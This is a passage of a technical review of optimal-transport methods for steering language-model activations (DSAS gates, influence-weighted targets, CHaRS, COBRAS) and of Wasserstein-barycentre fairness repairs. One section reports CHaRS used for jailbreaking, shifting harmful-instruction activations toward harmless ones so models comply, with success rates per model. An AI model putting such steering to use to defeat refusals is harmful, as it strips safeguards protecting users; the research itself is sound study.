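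|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 82% | 17% | 1.3% |
| LinEAS | 73% | 52% | 19% |
| Asking for both concepts in the prompt | – | 39% | 17% |

(The 73% is without the sparsity penalty and the 19% is with it.)

Linear-AcT is better than LinEAS at inducing a single concept but almost useless for inducing two together. LinEAS produced both concepts in 16% of texts even without the sparsity penalty, so most of its improvement over Linear-AcT on pairs has another cause. Linear-AcT's maps may overshoot in later layers, where applying two of them would push activations even further. Sparsity could explain some of the remaining improvement, because two maps that edit different neurons cannot directly undo each other's changes. LinEAS's lead over prompting is small, and a success rate of 19% is too low for most uses.

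### Deciding which tokens to move, and how far

LinEAS applies its maps to every token of every input, as if all text came from the source distribution. MiMiC avoids this with a yes-or-no decision. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gradual one instead. Their method, DSAS, takes an existing steering map T and moves each token's activation x only part of the way:

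T_gated(x) = (1 − h(x))x + h(x)T(x).

This is the partial map from the start of the report, except that the strength now depends on the activation. The gate h(x) is a logistic regression, one per layer, that estimates the probability that x comes from the source. It is trained on activations averaged over whole sentences, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic. With few sentences and thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two samples by chance, so the method first reduces the activations to their main directions of variation. Running the gate takes about two arithmetic operations per neuron, which is very little compared with the computation in a transformer layer.

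The gate compares the source with a control set, which contains inputs that steering should not affect. If the target is broad, such as non-toxic text in general, it can also serve as the control set. If the target is narrow, such as a set of refusals, the control set has to be broader than the target, or the gate may open for harmless inputs that don't resemble refusals. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues give the example of a model steered to mention pears, but only in text about fruit.

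If a single neuron has Gaussian source and target distributions with means δ apart and equal standard deviations σ, and the target serves as the control set, the effect of the gate can be calculated directly. For equally common classes, the ideal logistic gate h(x) falls from 1 to 0 around the midpoint between the means, with a steepest slope of −δ/(4σ²) when the target lies above the source. The gated shift x + δh(x) therefore preserves the order of points as long as δ is at most 2σ, whereas a yes-or-no gate always reverses the order of some points near the boundary. But the gated shift no longer matches the means. At δ = 2σ, it moves the source mean only about 77% of the way to the target mean, and it also moves the target mean by about 23% of δ.

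The gates also limit overshoot across layers. If an earlier edit has already made an activation less like the source, the next gate opens less, so the next map moves the activation less. This takes less compute than joint training, but it relies on classifiers fitted to the unedited model.

DSAS can also learn its gates together with LinEAS maps. The matching loss alone does not train the gates to close, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that the gates stayed open for nearly every input. They therefore penalized the difference between each control input's activations before and after steering. Control inputs should not move, so each one's target is its own original activation, and there is no transport problem to solve for them.

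In their experiments, adding DSAS to existing steering methods gave a better trade-off between toxicity and general performance. They also report stronger results than three other methods: CAST, which makes a yes-or-no decision based on similarity to a reference direction; MERA, which scales the edit by the distance to a classifier's boundary; and AlphaSteer, which learns a full matrix and so needs many more parameters. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, separate the same two decisions. They train an ensemble of classifiers, one per layer, to detect undesirable text, and transform the attention heads only when the ensemble detects it.

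### Giving some target sentences more weight

All these methods treat the target sentences as equally good examples of the desired behaviour. A sentence that mentions football in passing counts as much as one about a match, so the target distribution includes unrelated material. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) changes the target distribution by giving more weight to sentences that express the concept more strongly.

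They measure this with influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if training put slightly more weight on one example. The procedure is as follows:

1. Write a set of prompts, each with one completion that contains the concept and one that doesn't.
2. Find the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to favour the completions with the concept, averaged over the prompts.
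3. For each target sentence, estimate how far extra training on it would move the weights in that direction. The estimate gives less credit to changes that would strongly alter the model's other predictions.
4. Split the score into one part per layer, so that a sentence can count for a lot at one layer and little at another.
5. Standardise the scores within each layer and turn them into positive weights that sum to 1. A temperature setting determines how unequal the weights are.

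The sorted-pairing rule still applies, but a source point may now split its mass between several targets. If the target values 3, 4 and 8 in the running example have weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the source value 0 sends half its mass to 3 and half to 4, while 2 and 4 both go to 8. The least-squares line through these pairs is 1.125a + 4.25, which maps {0, 2, 4} to {4.25, 6.5, 8.75}. With equal weights the result was {2.5, 5, 7.5}.

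The weights can be used to fit each layer separately, as in Linear-AcT, or to train all layers jointly, as in LinEAS. In both cases they change only the target distribution, not the transport theory. They also reduce the effective number of samples, which is commonly measured as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the three target values in the example count as only two. At a very low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on a single sentence, and the fitted line sends every source value to that sentence's activation.

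Dixon and colleagues tested the method on reducing toxicity, inducing concepts and increasing truthfulness, and report that it outperformed existing transport methods while largely preserving perplexity and MMLU scores. They also found that influence scores rank sentences very differently from scores based on the similarity of activations. The method takes substantially more computation than Linear-AcT, which uses only the activations, because each influence score requires the gradient of the model's loss and an approximation to its curvature.

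## Maps that change from input to input (CHaRS and the spherical bridge)

Giving some target sentences more weight changes where a map sends activations, but the same map still applies to every input. The simplest map shifts every activation by the difference in means, which carries the source exactly onto the target only if the target is a shifted copy of the source. Toxic text includes threats, insults and obscenity, which a model may represent in separate regions that need different shifts to reach harmless text.

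*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces CHaRS, a method designed for this situation. CHaRS divides both distributions into clusters, uses optimal transport to pair the clusters, and gives each input a shift that depends on where it lies.

### How one shift can land between the targets

Suppose the source has two equally large, compact clusters centred at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the target has two clusters of the same shape centred at (4, 4) and (4, −4). The source mean is (0, 0) and the target mean is (4, 0), so the difference in means is (4, 0). Adding this difference to the source points moves their clusters to (4, 1) and (4, −1). Both are then between the target clusters, each 3 units from the nearer one.

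Moving the upper cluster by (4, 3) and the lower one by (4, −3) matches the target exactly. This raises the transport cost from 16 to 25, and the extra 9 equals the squared Wasserstein distance to the target that remains after the single shift. The Gaussian map gets closer than the single shift but still doesn't match the target exactly. If each cluster has a vertical standard deviation of 0.3, the map stretches the vertical direction by a factor of 3.84. This puts the centres near their targets, at (4, 3.84) and (4, −3.84), but makes each cluster 3.84 times as tall as it should be.

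### Do representations form clusters?

Abdullaev and colleagues plotted last-token activations from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in two dimensions and found visible groups. They also clustered Gemma2-9B's activations for harmful instructions using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups around their averages. People could label the ten groups by subject. One contained requests for malware, another plans for theft and fraud, and another fake reviews and misinformation.

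This evidence is only suggestive. K-means returns ten groups even when the points form one round cloud, and the groups may partly reflect wording, since all four published examples from the theft group begin with "Outline". A single shift can also be enough when the data has clusters. If the target clusters in the example were at (4, 1) and (4, −1), adding (4, 0) to every source point would match them exactly. Several shifts help only if different clusters need different displacements, and the plots do not show whether they do.

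### How CHaRS builds its map

The theory behind CHaRS treats the source and target as Gaussian mixtures, or weighted sums of Gaussian clouds. No formula gives the optimal map between two such mixtures, so Abdullaev and colleagues follow Julie Delon and Agnès Desolneux in considering only couplings that are themselves Gaussian mixtures. This reduces the problem to filling in a small table of how much mass each source cloud sends to each target cloud, where the cost per unit of mass is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two clouds. Because the restriction rules out some couplings, the minimum cost is at least as high as it would be without it.

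In practice they also assume that all the clouds have the same covariance, so that each pair of clouds needs only a shift. The method then works as follows:

1. Record the activations of the source and target texts.
2. Divide each set into K clusters with k-means. Call the source centres a_i and the target centres b_j.
3. Compute the squared distance between every source centre and every target centre, and run Sinkhorn's algorithm to find the mass P_ij that source cluster i sends to target cluster j.
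4. For a new activation x, compute its closeness to each source centre, k_i(x) = exp(−‖x − a_i‖²/h), where h grows with the median squared distance from x to the centres.
5. Average the shifts b_j − a_i, giving each the weight P_ij k_i(x):

v(x) = Σ P_ij k_i(x)(b_j − a_i) / Σ P_ij k_i(x).

6. Replace x with x + λv(x), where λ is the strength.

With K = 1 there is only one pair, so the weights cancel and v(x) is the difference in means, b_1 − a_1, for every x.

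In the two-cluster example, suppose the plan pairs the upper source cluster with the upper target cluster and the lower with the lower. An activation with 80% of its weight on the upper cluster moves by 0.8 · (4, 3) + 0.2 · (4, −3) = (4, 1.8). An activation halfway between the source clusters moves by (4, 0) and still lands in the gap. Any continuous map has to send some points into the gap, but few activations should lie halfway.

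Optimal transport determines only how the clusters are paired. The blended map is generally not the gradient of a convex function, and therefore not an optimal transport map. The moved points are also not guaranteed to follow the target distribution.

### What CHaRS achieved in its own tests

The main test was jailbreaking, or making a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Abdullaev and colleagues used 416 harmful instructions as the source and 512 harmless ones as the target, and tested the result on 104 other harmful instructions. The table shows the percentage of those 104 for which a classifier judged the model's output harmful.

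| Model | Difference in means | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 91.35 | 98.08 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.19 | 98.08 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 74.04 | 79.81 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89.42 | 95.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.35 | 95.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.23 | 95.19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.69 | 89.42 |

CHaRS did better on every model, but the gains amount to between one and seven instructions, since each of the 104 instructions counts for almost one percentage point. Abdullaev and colleagues break down the results by the number of clusters, K, for three models. For these models, the published figure is the one for the best K, which they seem to have chosen on the same 104 instructions. The success rate rose and fell irregularly with K, so picking the best of up to 15 values probably exaggerates the gain.

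On Qwen2.5-7B, the choice of pairing made a large difference with five clusters. The optimal transport pairing succeeded on 95.19% of instructions, compared with 76.92% for pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbour and 42.31% for a uniform pairing. However, five was the best number of clusters for optimal transport. When each method used its own best number, nearest-neighbour pairing succeeded on 94.23%, one instruction fewer than optimal transport.

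For toxicity, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted CHaRS layer by layer and compared it with Linear-AcT, the method that fits a line to each neuron.

| Model | Toxic (%): no edit | Toxic (%): Linear-AcT | Toxic (%): CHaRS | Perplexity: Linear-AcT | Perplexity: CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 14.62 | 15.06 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.80 | 1.93 | 1.23 | 9.32 | 9.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 10.36 | 10.61 |

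CHaRS reduced toxicity further on all three models, and on Llama3-8B the gap was much larger than the variation between runs. Compared with Linear-AcT, perplexity on Wikipedia text was higher in every case and MMLU scores were 0.2 to 1.1 points lower, although the paper states that CHaRS did not reduce general ability. A variant that keeps only the main directions in which the cluster shifts differ gave similar results.

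CHaRS also worked well on the image generator FLUX. Forty-four people compared its images with Linear-AcT's. For cyberpunk images, they preferred CHaRS in 54% of choices for style and 60% for faithfulness to the caption. For sketches, the figures were 79% and 63%.

### How much of the map is still one shift

The toxicity test lacks an obvious baseline, the difference in means itself. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, preprint, October 2026) supplies that baseline for two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B.

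Makarov begins with an identity. Let p_i and q_j be the shares of the source and target points in each cluster, and let D_i be the average displacement that the plan gives source cluster i:

D_i = (Σ_j P_ij b_j)/p_i − a_i.

Since each target cluster receives exactly its own share of the mass, averaging over the source clusters gives

Σ p_i D_i = Σ q_j b_j − Σ p_i a_i = μt − μs.

The average displacement is therefore the difference in means, whichever plan one uses. In the example, (4, 3) and (4, −3) average to (4, 0). If w_i(x) is the share of its weight that x gives to cluster i, it follows that

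v(x) = (μt − μs) + Σ (w_i(x) − p_i) D_i.

A clustered map can thus differ from the plain shift only for activations whose weights differ from the cluster sizes. With the settings in the released CHaRS code for toxicity, the weights nearly match the cluster sizes. The code fits four clusters to activations averaged over whole texts but applies the map to single tokens. The cluster centres lie close together and far from any single token, so each token is almost equally far from all four. For a typical token, the weights differed from the cluster sizes by 1.6% to 2.6%, and the average shift was within 3% of the difference in means.

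The generated text confirmed this. Makarov used the original CHaRS code to steer at every layer and compared the results with Mean-AcT, which adds the difference in means at each layer. Before the run, Makarov set equivalence margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The two methods were equivalent within these margins in all eight tests, which covered both models, two strengths and both measures. When Makarov steered a single layer at strength 2, CHaRS and the plain shift produced identical continuations for about half the prompts.

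These tests do not cover jailbreaking, or Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the models on which CHaRS had its largest reported advantages over Linear-AcT. But Makarov does cite a later paper on jailbreaking by Abdullaev and other colleagues, in which CHaRS beats the plain shift by only about one percentage point.

### What clusters and the transport plan add

Makarov used the identity to build a map that can differ from the plain shift. This "selective" map uses 32 clusters of individual tokens and a kernel ten times narrower, so each token's shift depends mainly on its nearest clusters. A control map uses the same clusters and plan but gives almost no weight to distance or cluster size, so nearly every token gets the same shift. The table compares the toxicity left by each map with that left by the difference in means at the same strength.

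| Map | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS code settings | +5% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −16% | −31% | −1% | −18% |
| Nearly constant shift | −22% | −30% | −14% | −29% |

The selective map clearly beat the difference in means at strength 3. Its text was less fluent at equal strength, but more fluent than text from a plain shift strong enough to reach the same toxicity. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the advantage on Granite. On Gemma, one of them confirmed it only at strength 3, and the other did not confirm it.

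The nearly constant shift also did well. On Gemma, the selective map had no significant advantage over it, so much of the gain there may come from a better single direction. On Granite, the selective map reduced toxicity further at strength 3, by an amount equal to 32% of the plain shift's toxicity. Makarov changed both the kernel width and the use of cluster sizes between these maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of treating tokens differently.

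At strength 1, where a transport map should take the source to the target, toxicity was only 4% to 6% lower with the selective map than with the plain shift, and the difference was not significant. The benefit appeared at strengths 2 and 3, which move activations two or three times as far as transport theory prescribes. At strength 3, even the plain shift raised perplexity by about a third.

The plan has a large effect once tokens follow their nearest clusters. The CHaRS code sets the regularisation ε to the median squared distance between source and target centres. In the two-cluster example this median is 33, and the upper source cluster moves as follows.

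| ε as a multiple of the median | Share sent to the upper target cluster | Displacement | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | (4, 3.00) | (4, 4.00) |
| 0.1 | 99% | (4, 2.94) | (4, 3.94) |
| 1 | 62% | (4, −0.05) | (4, 0.95) |
| very large | 50% | (4, −1.00) | (4, 0.00) |

At the code's setting, the clustered map is again almost the same as the single shift. With even more regularisation, both source clusters move towards the overall target mean. At strength 3, they would then pass through each other and end up in reversed order, at heights of −2 and 2.

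A similar distortion may explain Makarov's results. With ε equal to the median, the selective map at strength 3 reduced the text to repeated fragments. With ε at 0.1 or 0.01 times the median, the text was about as varied as with the plain shift. A selective map therefore needs a sharp pairing, but Makarov did not test whether optimal transport finds a better pairing than a simpler rule. The jailbreaking results with nearest-neighbour pairing suggest that the difference may be small.

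### Clustered maps on quantized models

Developers often quantize a model before deployment, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This changes the activations slightly, so a map fitted to the original model might no longer suit the quantized one. Makarov tested an 8-bit format, INT8, and a 4-bit format, NF4.

INT8 had little effect. NF4 made the unsteered models more toxic, by 12% for Granite and 8% for Gemma, though only the Granite increase remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When Makarov refitted maps on the NF4 models with the code's kernel width, the average clustered shift changed by 11% to 13% of its length. The difference in means changed by about the same amount. The identity leads us to expect this, since the average clustered shift stays close to the difference in means.

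The selective map kept its advantage over the plain shift on the quantized models. At strength 3, it left 29% to 46% less toxicity on Gemma and 56% to 60% less on Granite. A map fitted at full precision also worked on the NF4 models without refitting. The extra toxicity from reusing it was not statistically significant, and the confidence intervals put it at no more than 14% of the toxicity that the plain shift leaves.

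### Why Euclidean distance may be the wrong cost

CHaRS makes the shift depend on the input but still measures movement by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If an activation has length 10, doubling its length and rotating it by 60 degrees at constant length both move it a distance of 10, so Euclidean distance treats the two edits as equally large. But most language models normalise an activation before each block processes it, which removes its length, so the doubling barely affects the next block, while the rotation may affect it strongly.

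*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) treats activations as points on a sphere. In the four models studied, the length of the last token's activation varies little within a layer, with a standard deviation between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean. Straight-line transport can move the length outside its usual range. For example, the midpoint between two equally long activations 60 degrees apart is 13% shorter than either.

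Their method measures distance by angle and restores each activation's original length after the edit. This changes how samples are paired less than one might expect. Two unit vectors at an angle θ have a squared Euclidean distance of 2 − 2cos θ, which is 1 at 60 degrees, while the squared angle is 1.10. The main difference is that an edit can no longer change an activation's length. Rotations of the same size count equally in every direction, so the method doesn't address the earlier objection that some directions affect the output more than others.

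### The Schrödinger bridge

A Schrödinger bridge, named after the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, is the most plausible way for randomly moving particles to get from one distribution to another. Suppose particles diffuse at random, and we observe where they lie at the start and at the end. Many collections of paths fit both observations. The bridge is the one that departs least from ordinary diffusion:

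minimise KL(P‖Q) over path distributions P that start at P_s and end at P_t,

where Q describes ordinary diffusion and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In the method of Dalili and colleagues, which they call COBRAS, P_s contains activations that go with undesired behaviour, P_t contains activations that go with desired behaviour, and Q is diffusion on the sphere.

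The problem looks harder than optimal transport, but it reduces to a familiar one. The divergence splits into a term for the pairs of start and end points and a term for the paths between them. Copying ordinary diffusion between each pair makes the path term zero, so only the pairing remains. Dalili and colleagues approximate the probability that diffusion links two points at an angle θ as proportional to exp(−θ²/ε), where ε grows with the amount of diffusion. Minimising the remaining term is then the same as minimising

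Σ θ_ij² P_ij + ε Σ P_ij log P_ij.

This is entropic optimal transport with squared angle as the cost, and Sinkhorn's algorithm solves it.

### From the bridge to a steering direction

The bridge describes random paths, but steering needs a definite direction at each activation. In the continuous theory, two positive functions describe the bridge, with φ carrying information forward from the start and ψ carrying it backward from the end. Points that follow the gradient of log(ψ/φ), scaled by the amount of diffusion, have the same distribution at each time as the random paths.

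COBRAS approximates this gradient from samples. At an activation x, its direction is

v(x) = Σ w_i⁺ log_x(h_i⁺) − Σ w_j⁻ log_x(h_j⁻).

Here h_i⁺ and h_j⁻ are the desired and undesired samples, and log_x(h) is an arrow at x that points along the sphere towards h, whose length is the angle between x and h. The first sum pulls x towards desired samples, and the second pushes it away from undesired ones. A desired sample gets a large weight if it lies near x and the fitted bridge links it to undesired samples that also lie near x. The weights in each sum add up to 1.

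In flat space, log_x(h) would be h − x, and the two copies of x would cancel, leaving the weighted mean of the desired samples minus the weighted mean of the undesired ones. COBRAS therefore amounts to a local difference in means on a sphere. It resembles CHaRS with every sample treated as its own cluster.

To apply the edit, COBRAS repeats three operations, ten times in some of the experiments:

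1. Compute v(x) at the current point.
2. Discard its length and keep only its direction.
3. Move a fixed small angle in that direction along the sphere.

Two factors set the size of the angle. One shrinks the edit if the activation already points in the desired direction, much like the gates in DSAS. The other, the support gate, weakens the edit or switches it off if the prompt is unlike the samples used for fitting.

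The bridge supplies a direction and a test of familiarity, but not a minimal edit. Since the method discards the length of v(x), the user chooses how far an activation moves instead of taking the distance from the transport problem. The approximation also leaves out two terms of the gradient, so the moved activations aren't guaranteed to follow the target distribution, even in theory.

### COBRAS against seven other methods

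Dalili and colleagues compared COBRAS with seven steering methods on four models, measuring helpfulness, toxicity and truthfulness. The table shows truthfulness as the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were true multiplied by the percentage that were informative. The table omits representation engineering, whose score was always within one point of the unedited model's. ODESteer follows a learned direction in several steps through flat space, and SphericalSteer rotates activations towards a single direction.

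| Method | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 29.1 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 64.8 |
| ITI | 32.8 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 65.0 |
| CAA (difference in means) | 37.9 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 67.7 |
| MiMiC | 32.9 | 41.6 | 52.8 | 62.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 40.0 | 42.7 | 51.0 | 67.0 |
| ODESteer | 32.1 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 69.2 |
| SphericalSteer | 37.7 | 60.8 | 63.5 | 61.4 |
| COBRAS | 40.3 | 66.4 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

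COBRAS had the highest score on every model, but only its lead on Llama3.1-8B was clearly larger than the variation between runs. On Mistral-7B, it raised the share of true answers from 41.7% to 85.2%, but the share of informative answers fell from 94.8% to 80.3%. COBRAS also had the lowest toxicity on three models, though its lead was clear only on Llama3.1-8B (0.107 against 0.123 for SphericalSteer). On Falcon-7B, CAA reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity to 75.6, compared with 15.3 for COBRAS.

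The difference in means beat both MiMiC and Linear-AcT on three of the four models, although those methods match the target more closely. It is unclear from this comparison whether that is because closer matching is unhelpful or because the methods moved activations by different amounts.

There is limited evidence that the sphere itself helps. Dalili and colleagues report that COBRAS did worse on Llama3.1-8B when they replaced the sphere with flat space, but they describe this test on only that model. Among the baselines, SphericalSteer did better than the flat-space ODESteer on two models and worse on the other two.

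COBRAS also preserved performance on tasks unlike the fitting data, mainly because of its support gate. On MMLU questions, the gate reduced the edit to less than 0.1% of its normal size on both models for which Dalili and colleagues report this figure, so the score could hardly change. The prompts for MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also had a different format from the TruthfulQA prompts, which probably made them easier to recognise. A simpler gate, based on the distance to nearby undesired samples, preserved the performance of CAA, ODESteer and SphericalSteer about as well. When every method used this simpler gate, COBRAS scored 63.6 for truthfulness and SphericalSteer scored 61.7.

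### Flexibility and the number of samples

A map with more parts can correct larger errors of shape, but each part has fewer samples to learn from. Suppose the two-cluster example has the same centres but 2,000 dimensions, and every cluster has a variance of 1 in each dimension. Suppose we even know which cluster each sample belongs to. With n samples on each side, the estimated shift for one cluster has an average squared error of 8,000/n. If we use the estimated difference in means instead, the average squared error for that cluster is 9 + 4,017/n. The 9 comes from using one shift for both clusters. Separate shifts are therefore more accurate only with more than about 440 samples per side. With 32 sentences per side, as in the LinEAS experiments, the single shift would be much more accurate.

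The experiments point the same way. When Abdullaev and colleagues let each cluster have its own variance in every dimension, success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 95.19% to 86.54%, and they suggest that too few samples may be the reason. Five clusters from 416 instructions leave about 83 per cluster. Makarov's selective map could support 32 clusters because it used individual tokens, about 30,000 per side, or more than 900 per cluster. (Tokens from the same comment are related, so they carry less information than 900 independent samples would.)

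COBRAS avoids fixed clusters, but its local averages also depend on having enough samples nearby. Using a quarter of the data and only two steps lowered its truthfulness score by 1.8 points and cut the slowdown in text generation from 32% to 7%. This suggests that it needs less data than one might expect of such a flexible method. Dalili and colleagues describe ablations that remove the gate, the sphere or the adjustment for alignment, but none that removes the transport weights. Weighting samples by nearness alone would be a simple test of whether the bridge improves the direction.

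## Making predictions fair with a shared target distribution

Steering moves a model from an unwanted behaviour towards a wanted one, but when the two distributions belong to groups of people, such as men and women, neither is the obvious target. Fairness researchers therefore often move both groups to a third distribution that lies between them. They mostly do this to a model's predictions or input features, and less often to its hidden representations. When a prediction is a single number, as it often is, sorting solves the transport problem exactly, and the shortage of samples that limits steering matters much less.

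### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If g is the prediction and S the group, then for every threshold t and any two groups s and s′,

P(g ≤ t | S = s) = P(g ≤ t | S = s′).

A bank that scores loan applicants with such a model accepts the same share of men and women at any cut-off it chooses. This requires full matching of the two groups' score distributions, since equal averages are not enough. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) measures violations by the largest difference between the groups' acceptance rates over all cut-offs. This difference is 0 at parity and 1 if some cut-off separates the groups completely.

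Many different sets of predictions satisfy parity, including giving everyone the same score and assigning scores at random. As with concept erasure, the task is to find the edit that achieves parity with the least change.

### Why the groups meet in the middle

Suppose a model gives the scores {2, 4, 6} to group A and {4, 6, 11} to group B, and the groups are equally large. Matching the scores in sorted order pairs 2 with 4, 4 with 6 and 6 with 11, so the squared Wasserstein distance between the groups is (4 + 4 + 25)/3 = 11. The table compares three distributions that both groups could share.

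| Shared target | Scores | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's scores | 4, 6, 11 | 5.5 |
| All scores pooled | 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 11 | 5.5 |
| Midpoints of the sorted pairs | 3, 5, 8.5 | 2.75 |

Moving A onto B moves half the people the whole distance, while meeting at the midpoints moves everyone half the distance, so the squared distance per person moved is a quarter as large.

The midpoints are the Wasserstein barycentre of the two groups, the distribution ν with the smallest value of Σ p_s W2²(μ_s, ν), where μ_s is the distribution of scores in group s and p_s is the group's share of the population. In one dimension, its quantile function is the weighted average of the groups' quantile functions:

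Q(r) = Σ p_s Q_s(r).

This is because the squared Wasserstein distance on the line is the average squared gap between quantiles, and at each quantile level r, the weighted mean minimises the weighted sum of squared gaps.

The reduction in mean squared displacement depends on the sizes of the groups. If one group has share p, the mean squared displacement is p(1 − p)W2² when both groups move to the barycentre, and pW2² when that group moves onto the other. For a minority of 10%, using the barycentre reduces it by only a tenth, and members of the minority move 90% of the distance to the other group.

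The idea that both groups should move also comes partly from minimizing squared distance. With plain distance, the total movement would be the same wherever two groups of equal size met between their paired scores. If the groups differed in size, the total would be smallest when the smaller group moved all the way to the larger one's scores.

### The price of parity

For regression under squared loss, the accuracy lost by requiring parity equals the transport cost. Chzhen and colleagues proved this in 2020, and Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet proved it independently the same year in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*.

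Let f(x, s) = E[Y | x, s] be the best prediction of an outcome Y for a person in group s with features x, and assume that the predictions have a density in each group. The smallest increase in mean squared error that parity allows is then

min over ν of Σ p_s W2²(μ_s, ν),

and the fair predictor that attains it is

g(x, s) = Σ p_s′ Q_s′(F_s(f(x, s))), with the sum over all groups s′.

The proof begins by comparing errors. Since f is the average outcome given x and s, the cross term vanishes when we expand the square, and

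E(Y − g)² = E(Y − f)² + E(f − g)².

The extra error is therefore the average squared change to the predictions. Within group s, the pairs (f, g) form a coupling of μ_s with ν, the distribution of g in that group, so their average squared difference is at least W2²(μ_s, ν). Parity requires ν to be the same for every group, so the extra error is at least the weighted sum above. Mapping each group's predictions to the barycentre in rank order attains the minimum of that sum.

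If the scores in the example are the best predictions and have a mean squared error of 10, no predictor with demographic parity can have an error below 12.75. Of the 2.75 increase, 2.25 comes from shifting each group so that both average 5.5, and the other 0.5 comes from equalising the shapes of their distributions.

We apply the formula to one person by finding their rank within their own group, looking up the score at that rank in every group, and averaging the results. The top member of A has a score of 6, the top member of B has 11, and both receive 8.5. Chzhen and colleagues present the scores as salaries and calculate the change in such a pair's combined pay, which can rise or fall when the groups differ in size. Total pay across the whole population stays the same because the barycentre has the same mean as the original predictions.

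The error is guaranteed to rise by exactly the transport cost only if f is the best predictor. For an imperfect model, the formula still gives the smallest change to its predictions, but the error may rise by more or less than the transport cost, or even fall if its predictions overstated the difference between the groups.

### Fair regression in practice

Chzhen and colleagues turn the formula into a procedure that works on top of any regression model:

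1. Train the model on labelled data.
2. Run it on further people from each group, whose outcomes need not be known, and add a tiny amount of noise to each prediction to break ties.
3. Split each group's predictions into two halves and sort both.
4. For a new person, find the rank of their prediction in one half of their own group.
5. Look up the prediction at that rank in the other half of every group, and average these values with the groups' shares as weights.

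If the smaller of two groups supplies N people in step 2, the expected gap between the groups is at most 6/√(N + 1), regardless of the model's quality or the number of input features. When N is 10,000, the bound is 0.06.

They tested the procedure on five datasets, with race as the protected attribute in the first three and gender in the other two. The table gives their results for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It also includes an earlier method for fair regression by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu.

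| Predicted outcome | Error: no edit | Error: Agarwal | Error: barycentre | Gap: no edit | Gap: Agarwal | Gap: barycentre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Law students' grades | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Grades in a US youth survey | 0.055 | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' final grades | 3.59 | 3.87 | 4.18 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
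| University students' grades | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The barycentre method has the smallest gap and the largest error on every dataset. Since the methods stop at different gaps, these results don't show which reaches a given gap with the least error. Finding out would require comparing the barycentre with other maps that reach parity, such as one that moves one group onto the other.

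The law students' results also suggest that some of the extra error was not required for parity and probably comes from estimation. Predicted grades there lie between 0 and 1, and the gap was only 0.11 before the edit. For the theorem to account for the full 0.018 rise in error, the edit would have to change predictions as much as moving 7% of one group across the entire scale, even if the groups were equally large.

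### Repairing the input features

Editing the features instead lets anyone train any model on them. If the features carry no information about a person's group, no decision based on them can favour one group.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) develops this idea for disparate impact, a concept in US law. A selection procedure has disparate impact if it looks neutral but selects groups at very different rates. A common rule of thumb is that the minority's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's.

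Their repair treats each feature separately, replacing a person's value with the median of the groups' values at that person's rank within their own group. The median minimises the sum of unsquared distances to those values. For two groups they use the midpoint, which is also the equally weighted barycentre under squared distance. In their example, women's test scores have mean 550 and standard deviation 100, and men's have mean 400 and standard deviation 50. The repaired scores have mean 475 and standard deviation 75, so a woman with 750 and a man with 500, each two standard deviations above their group's mean, both receive 625.

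Feldman and colleagues measured a classifier's performance after full repair by averaging its accuracy on the two outcomes. On Adult, a dataset of US census records, the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing gender information lowered performance only from about 74% to 72%. On German credit records, removing age information lowered performance from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing.

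Transporting each feature separately can leave differences in how the features vary together, as it does for neurons in Activation Transport. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) instead transports all the features at once. It also shows that if a person's probability of success changes by at most K per unit of movement in the features, repair raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most 2√2·K times the square root of the weighted transport cost. The barycentre minimises this bound, which is a reason to choose it as the target, though the actual increase may be much smaller.

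When the samples differ in size, a point may have several destinations. One version of the repair moves the point to the average of these destinations, and another splits it into weighted copies. They tested the repair on five numerical features from the Adult dataset, training classifiers on unedited data and applying them to 2,500 repaired records.

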